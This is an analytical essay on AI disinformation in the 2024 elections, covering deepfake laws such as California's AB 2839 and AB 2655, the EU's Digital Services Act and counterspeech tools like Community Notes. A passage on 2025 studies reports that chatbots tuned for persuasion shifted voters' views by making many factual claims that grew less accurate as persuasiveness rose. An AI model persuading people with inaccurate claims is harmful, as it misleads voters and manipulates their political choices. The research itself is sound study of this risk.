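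It is less clear whether AI fakes make people distrust everything. In a small German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues (2024), which Simon and Altay discuss, people who had seen deepfakes rated all kinds of media as less credible. Schiff and colleagues generally found that false claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media. Both results could be right, because seeing a fake is different from hearing a politician allege one. For now, the objection is a good reason not to assume that fakes are harmless if they change no votes, but it doesn't establish that they did much harm in 2024.

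### Organised interference in 2024

In late August 2024, Mchangama told Rindsberg that nobody knew of a coordinated campaign to disrupt that year's elections. But on 4 September, the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 internet domains used by the Russian operation Doppelgänger. According to the department, one of the operation's aims was to influence the American presidential election. The research group EU DisinfoLab had already exposed Doppelgänger in September 2022, and the operation was active before the European elections in June 2024.

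AI played a supporting part in Doppelgänger. The Justice Department said the operation had used AI tools to create some of its paid adverts on social media, and OpenAI had reported in May that people linked to the operation were using the company's models to translate articles and write comments. But Doppelgänger's main trick was to copy a newspaper's design and register a web address close to the real one, which people could do long before generative AI. Similarly, in a September assessment quoted by Simon and Altay, American intelligence agencies said generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

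Romania is the more serious case, but it happened after Mchangama's remark, so it isn't evidence that he was wrong at the time. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had little chance according to most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. Romania's president then declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, with payments to influencers and some 25,000 accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

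The court's ruling referred to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", as well as undeclared campaign money. Yet the documents mostly described accounts acting together, paid promotion and TikTok's recommendations, none of which depends on generative AI, and no deepfake was central to the affair. It was also hard to tell who was responsible. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up promoting Georgescu.

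Neither case is good evidence that AI made coordinated campaigns dangerous. But Romania is a problem for Mchangama's broader claim that disinformation rarely changes votes. A candidate with almost no conventional campaign gained support very quickly while an organised network was promoting him. He also appealed to voters fed up with the established parties, and nobody has established how much each factor contributed. Annulling the election on such evidence was a drastic step.

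### Whether preparation prevented harm

Perhaps AI disinformation had little effect in 2024 because so many people had prepared for it. Tommaso Canetta suggested this about the European elections, and Simon and Altay allow that the concern they call exaggerated may have contributed to the good outcome. In *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation* (2024), Andrew Chadwick and Nick Jennings say that people are already less susceptible than they were, though the threat from deepfakes has not gone away. If the warnings helped make people more suspicious, they did some good even though the predictions failed.

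The alarm about AI disinformation may also have done harm. Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries and found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. More warnings could make them doubt true news even more.

New laws explain only a little of why AI content had limited impact in the 2024 elections. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a colleague of Mchangama's at The Future of Free Speech, argues in *The AI Election Panic* (2025) that this limited impact should discourage governments from banning political deepfakes outright. His case would be weak if such bans had kept the impact low, but in Europe at least they did not. The EU's AI Act became law only in August 2024, and its duty to label deepfakes did not apply that year. California passed its two election laws in September, when the campaign was nearly over.

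The case of the United States is less clear. About 20 states had laws on election deepfakes by November 2024, and the Federal Communications Commission had banned AI-generated voices in robocalls soon after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. It would be hard to prove whether these rules deterred anyone.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI election content, and several began to label or watermark AI images. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. Many of those requests were presumably jokes, and people who wanted a fake could use other tools, such as Grok, the chatbot on X, which readily drew the candidates from August onwards. This suggests that refusals were not the main reason there were so few deceptive fakes,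 though they may have helped.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act also required large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The act isn't specific to AI, but it applied during the elections, so the European result doesn't show what would have happened without regulation.

### Elections after 2024

Even a complete account of 2024 would cover only the technology available then. In their analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler judged the effect of AI negligible so far but expected greater disruption later. The strongest evidence for their expectation concerns chatbots that argue with voters, a use of AI that Sam Altman had warned Congress about.

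*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, reports one of two large sets of experiments that appeared in December 2025. Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. About two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video adverts in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

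Kobe Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science. They measured agreement with statements about political issues on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A model trained and instructed to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. More than a third of the effect of a conversation remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

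These results weaken the argument from the failure of campaign advertising, because a chatbot, unlike an advert, can answer a voter's particular objections. But a 10-point shift on a scale of support is not the same as a 10-point swing in an election. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid. A real campaign would first have to persuade its opponents' supporters to talk to its chatbot, and Simon and Altay had already cited Chen and colleagues (2025) on how costly it is to reach people this way. Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment during the 2024 campaign, so the ability to persuade existed by then, but nobody had a cheap way to get millions of undecided or hostile voters to talk to a chatbot.

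Campaigns also use deepfakes openly in their own adverts. In October 2025, about a year before the American midterms, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying of the government shutdown that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a news site, but not on camera. The advert is evidence that campaigns use AI, but not that such adverts work. Research on ordinary adverts is a reason to expect small effects.

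## Whether the fears led to harmful limits on speech

Mchangama expects officials to eventually use laws against falsehood to restrict lawful speech. In his account, when a new technology alarms people in authority, legislators respond by restricting something vague, such as "disinformation" or "fake news". Officials then need the power to decide what is false.

Mchangama counts 91 laws restricting speech between 2016 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so fear of generative AI can have inspired very few of them. Laws that began with other fears can still support his view that such restrictions are dangerous, but they are not evidence that the AI alarm of 2024 led to harmful limits on speech. The number is best treated as Mchangama's own claim rather than an established count, and even an exact count would not measure how often authorities had used the laws against lawful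 speech.

Some people who want governments to do more about online harm share his complaint about vagueness. Britain's official reviewer of terrorism laws called disinformation "a concept of limited use if any use" in the address *Disinformation v Emotional Manipulation* (2026) and proposed emotional manipulation as a better benchmark. But a law against emotional manipulation might be no easier to apply, since most political speeches try to stir emotion.

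### California's two laws

California is the clearest test of Mchangama's argument that fears led to harmful limits on speech, because fear of AI plainly drove its laws. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advert, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". After Elon Musk shared it on X, Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Newsom signed two laws on 17 September, and Kohls sued within minutes.

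One law, AB 2839, allowed lawsuits for damages against people who knowingly distributed "materially deceptive" election communications. It covered the 120 days before an election, according to The Washington Times (2025). Satirists could still post deepfakes if they labelled them. The other law, AB 2655, would have required the largest online platforms to block election deepfakes they knew to be deceptive in the period near a vote, and to label them at other times. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2025, too late for the presidential election.

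Mchangama objected that both laws probably violated the First Amendment, which protects even false political speech. He also pointed out that they would ban the many AI parodies of Donald Trump.

Marc Berman, the state assembly member who introduced AB 2655, made the main argument for it. In *A California bill would ban deepfakes that could swing the election*, he argued that one fake on the eve of a close vote could swing a few thousand ballots, and that one or two can decide a local race. He also worried about fakes of election officials, such as a recording in which a county registrar seems to admit that someone has hacked the voting machines. That is a stronger example than a mock advert, because it could make people doubt the count whichever candidate they support.

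Berman called the bill narrowly tailored, but its definition of deceptive content was broad enough to include a lot of good satire about candidates. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, the definition covered anything that portrayed candidates as saying something they hadn't said and was "reasonably likely" to harm their reputations or chances of winning.

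The two sides' experts then argued about whether deepfakes did enough harm to justify the laws. R. Michael Alvarez, for the state, argued that they may confuse voters and make them distrust institutions. He also called them "sticky", meaning that they continue to influence people who know they are fake, which would make corrections ineffective. The plaintiffs hired John Ayers, a public-health researcher who studies misinformation, to answer him. Ayers, in *Declaration of John W. Ayers*, wrote that Alvarez had cited only three studies of deepfakes and that none supported these claims:

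- Dobber and colleagues (2020) showed people a fake in which a Dutch Christian politician joked about the crucifixion. It had a modest effect on their opinion of him.
- Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) found, in Ayers's summary, that their deepfake did not deceive participants.
- Barari and colleagues (2025) found deepfakes no more persuasive or deceptive than traditional media.

This is weak support for a ban. However, people can be unsure what is real without believing a fake, so an experiment in which a deepfake deceived nobody doesn't refute Alvarez's point about confusion. Ayers also concluded that the laws would bring the public no benefit in limiting deception, but three experiments on other fakes can't establish that.

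Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, California's law against election deepfakes, on 2 October 2024, about two weeks after it took effect. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, he accepted that California had a valid interest in protecting elections but preferred counterspeech as the remedy. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as the Associated Press reported in *California's new law against election deepfakes blocked by judge* (2024). Governor Newsom's spokesman answered that satire was "alive and well in California".

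In August 2025 Mendez ruled against both laws, but on different grounds. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on the law's conflict with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Mendez did not decide the First Amendment arguments against AB 2655, according to Legal Newsline.

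Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers, he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and that California had gone straight to censorship instead of relying on fact-checking and counterspeech. He also found the law too vague, since the state itself could not say whether the Harris video broke it. He thought that forcing satirists to use labels would "kill the joke". He still accepted that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity".

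California appealed in September 2025. The appeal briefs that Kohls's lawyers describe and the one from Cahill (2026), X's law firm, all concern AB 2655. Both sides had filed by March 2026, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Mchangama's view that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment matches the court's ruling, and the case supports his claim that alarm produces vague laws. It supports the rest of his sequence less well, because the power to judge what was deceptive went mainly to courts and platforms, not to officials, and Mendez stopped the law before anyone had much time to use it. He stopped it that early partly because American courts protect political speech unusually strongly, so a similar law might last longer elsewhere.

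Minnesota has gone further than California by making it a crime to spread a deepfake before an election with intent to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the outcome. Calvet-Bademunt objects that both terms are subjective and central to political speech. Almost any campaign message is meant to influence the outcome. Kohls has challenged that law too. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the lawyer Matthew Shapanka found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

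### European measures

Most of the European measures that Mchangama and Kosseff criticise had little to do with AI. The EU suspended the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 4 March the European Commission told social media companies to stop users from broadcasting any RT or Sputnik content. In the Reason excerpt, Mchangama and Kosseff point out that this instruction was broad enough to cover users who posted a clip to rebut it. They also doubt that the ban is temporary, because one condition for lifting it is that Russia "cease propaganda actions" against the EU.

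Both criticisms are fair, but the ban only partly fits Mchangama's sequence. The EU justified it partly by citing the "distortion of facts", yet it applies to everything from the listed outlets, true or false, so nobody has to judge whether a particular report is accurate. The ban is better evidence that governments restrict speech during a war than that they misuse a power to decide what is false.

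The Digital Services Act (DSA) is harder to attribute to fears of AI disinformation, because it is older than those fears and covers much more than AI. Mchangama and Kosseff write that the European Commission sent platforms "menacing letters" before the 2024 European elections, and they count these letters among the responses to fears that included AI deepfakes.

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, and Dean Jackson, a researcher on democracy and technology, reject the charge that the EU's Digital Services Act is censorship. In *Regulation or Repression?* (2025), they describe it as primarily a transparency law. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, share data with researchers and let users appeal when moderators restrict their posts. DiResta and Jackson write that the law cannot require platforms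 to remove content that is legal in Europe, and that authorities must publicly disclose removal requests.

DiResta and Jackson nevertheless accept several criticisms of the EU's disinformation code, a set of voluntary commitments that became part of the DSA framework in July 2025. They agree that "disinformation" often includes legal speech, that the code never clearly defines the term, and that a bad government could abuse the rules. They also say that platforms may formally opt out of the code but in practice will have to show that they are reducing disinformation by similar means.

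That last point explains how platforms could remove lawful speech without being ordered to. A platform that fails to meet its DSA duties risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, while taking down a lawful post usually carries little risk. A cautious company might therefore remove too much. To show that this happened in 2024, Mchangama and Kosseff would need examples of lawful posts that platforms took down because of the Commission's letters, and the Reason excerpt contains none. DiResta and Jackson are right about what the DSA requires, but Mchangama's worry that it encourages platforms to remove lawful speech is still reasonable.

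The EU's AI Act deals more directly with AI, though the Commission proposed it in 2021, well before the election warnings. Calvet-Bademunt worries more about the duty it places on developers of powerful AI models to limit harm to "society as a whole" than about its labels for AI content. A cautious developer could take that duty as a reason to keep a model from criticizing a government. This would limit what people can write with AI, even if no authority banned any deepfakes.

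In May 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European Democracy Shield, part of which would detect "malign information or propaganda" and make sure that platforms "swiftly removed and blocked" it. I-CONnect's *Digital Militant Democracy* later described the Shield in much milder terms, as an effort to make democratic institutions and elections more resilient to disinformation. The promise is good evidence that alarm led a senior politician to propose removing a vague category of speech, but it isn't evidence that anyone lost the right to speak.

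The same is true of Cyprus, where a bill of July 2024 would have made spreading "fake news" a crime with up to five years in prison. This offence best fits Mchangama's fears, because prosecutors would have to decide which news was fake and journalists would be obvious targets. But it was only a proposal when Mchangama and Kosseff cited it, and they don't link it to AI specifically. They also mention the platform of Germany's 2025 coalition, which stated that free speech does not protect deliberately false claims of fact and promised a new media oversight body.

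Thomas Keck, who teaches and writes about free-speech law, thinks Mchangama and Kosseff draw a "false equivalence" between democracies and autocracies. In a review of their book, Keck shares some of their concerns about EU internet rules and finds many of their criticisms of Germany's 2017 internet law persuasive. But he argues that similar restrictions have very different effects in Germany and Turkey. Mchangama and Kosseff suggest that Germany's law led Russia, Turkey and Venezuela to adopt similar ones, but Keck says they provide "no real evidence" for this.

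Keck's objection also applies to Mchangama and Kosseff's treatment of the European Court of Human Rights. He argues that the court defers to stable democracies such as France when they restrict extremist speech, but not to Turkey or Russia when they impose similar-looking rules. If so, at least one institution can tell a defensive restriction from an abusive one, and a vague law need not end in abuse. Mchangama and Kosseff describe the court as more sceptical of disinformation laws than of hate-speech bans. But they also note that in 2021 it rejected a complaint from a local Polish newspaper that had paid a fine under an election law for publishing unverified claims about a mayoral candidate.

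Keck's broader criticism is that stories of censorship can't show whether speech is less free than it used to be. Someone could have filled a similar book with examples from the 1980s. This is a serious problem for the claim of a "free speech recession", but a less serious one for the narrower claim that particular laws are badly written.

### Alternatives to restricting speech

In his essay for *Persuasion*, Mchangama cited Taiwan as proof that a democracy can resist disinformation with very little censorship. Much of this is accurate. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* describes an active network of civil-society fact-checkers, including Cofacts and MyGoPen, some of which use volunteers to respond quickly. In 2022 the government proposed a law modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act, then withdrew it because the public feared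 censorship.

But Taiwan also uses criminal law. Its Anti-Infiltration Act, which parliament passed before the 2020 elections, carries up to five years in prison for people who receive support from "hostile external forces" and aim to disrupt elections. The Cypriot bill has the same maximum sentence. The opposition KMT warns that governments could use the act for political ends and violate basic rights. A 2024 anti-fraud law fines platforms that fail to remove fake adverts, such as a video in which a celebrity seems to endorse a product. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says deepfake adverts have since disappeared from Facebook and YouTube there.

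These laws differ from the ones Mchangama fears, because the Anti-Infiltration Act applies only when there is foreign backing and the fraud law deals with scams. Neither makes a false political claim a crime in itself. Taiwan's experience therefore supports his preference for fact-checking over bans on such claims, but not the idea that fact-checking alone was enough. Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that tracks disinformation, says that fact-checkers can respond only after a falsehood has spread.

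Crowd-sourced notes are another form of counterspeech. Under X's Community Notes, volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and X displays a note once enough contributors with different viewpoints rate it helpful. In his evidence against the California laws, Ayers cites Renault and colleagues (2024), who examined about 285,000 notes and found that adding one roughly halved a post's reposts. Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that Americans trusted these explanations more than simple warning flags. Most of this research isn't about political deepfakes, though, and a note helps only if it appears in time.

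The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that notes are often late. de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, analysed a year of data from X and found a median delay of more than 15 hours before a helpful note appeared. Most people see a post in its first hours. If three quarters of the reposts happen before a note appears, a note that halves the rest reduces the total by only an eighth. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10 percent of the widely shared false claims in the sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

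The problem is worse for political topics because notes need agreement between people who usually disagree. Accurate notes on divisive events often went unpublished, while about half of the published notes concerned culture, lifestyle and other light topics. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that people trust the system partly because it requires this agreement, so making notes easier to publish could damage that trust. They recommend combining notes with professional fact-checking. If a fake recording were released the night before an election, a correction delayed by 15 hours could appear after many people had voted.

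Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama's colleague, recommends slower remedies. He wants researchers to have better access to platforms' data, and governments, companies and civil society to teach people how to judge what they see. He also points out that laws against defamation and fraud already cover some deepfakes. Better data would help to show whether the fakes changed anyone's vote, which the studies of 2024 could not establish. Getting that data would require some regulation, so Calvet-Bademunt welcomes the DSA's transparency rules. He agrees with DiResta and Jackson that a law can make platforms more open without specifying what they must remove.

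Mchangama still objected to the DSA in an interview with ECPS on 23 October 2026, *Liberal Institutions Are Becoming Increasingly Illiberal in Their Attempts to Fight Populism*. He argues that public trust has collapsed and that institutions have responded to the public's mistrust by mistrusting the public. He expects this to become a vicious cycle that weakens democracy, and he calls government control "a cure worse than the disease". He prefers decentralisation, transparency and more power for users. His 2024 article was about panic over AI-powered lies, and the interview also covers the danger that AI will make censorship easier.
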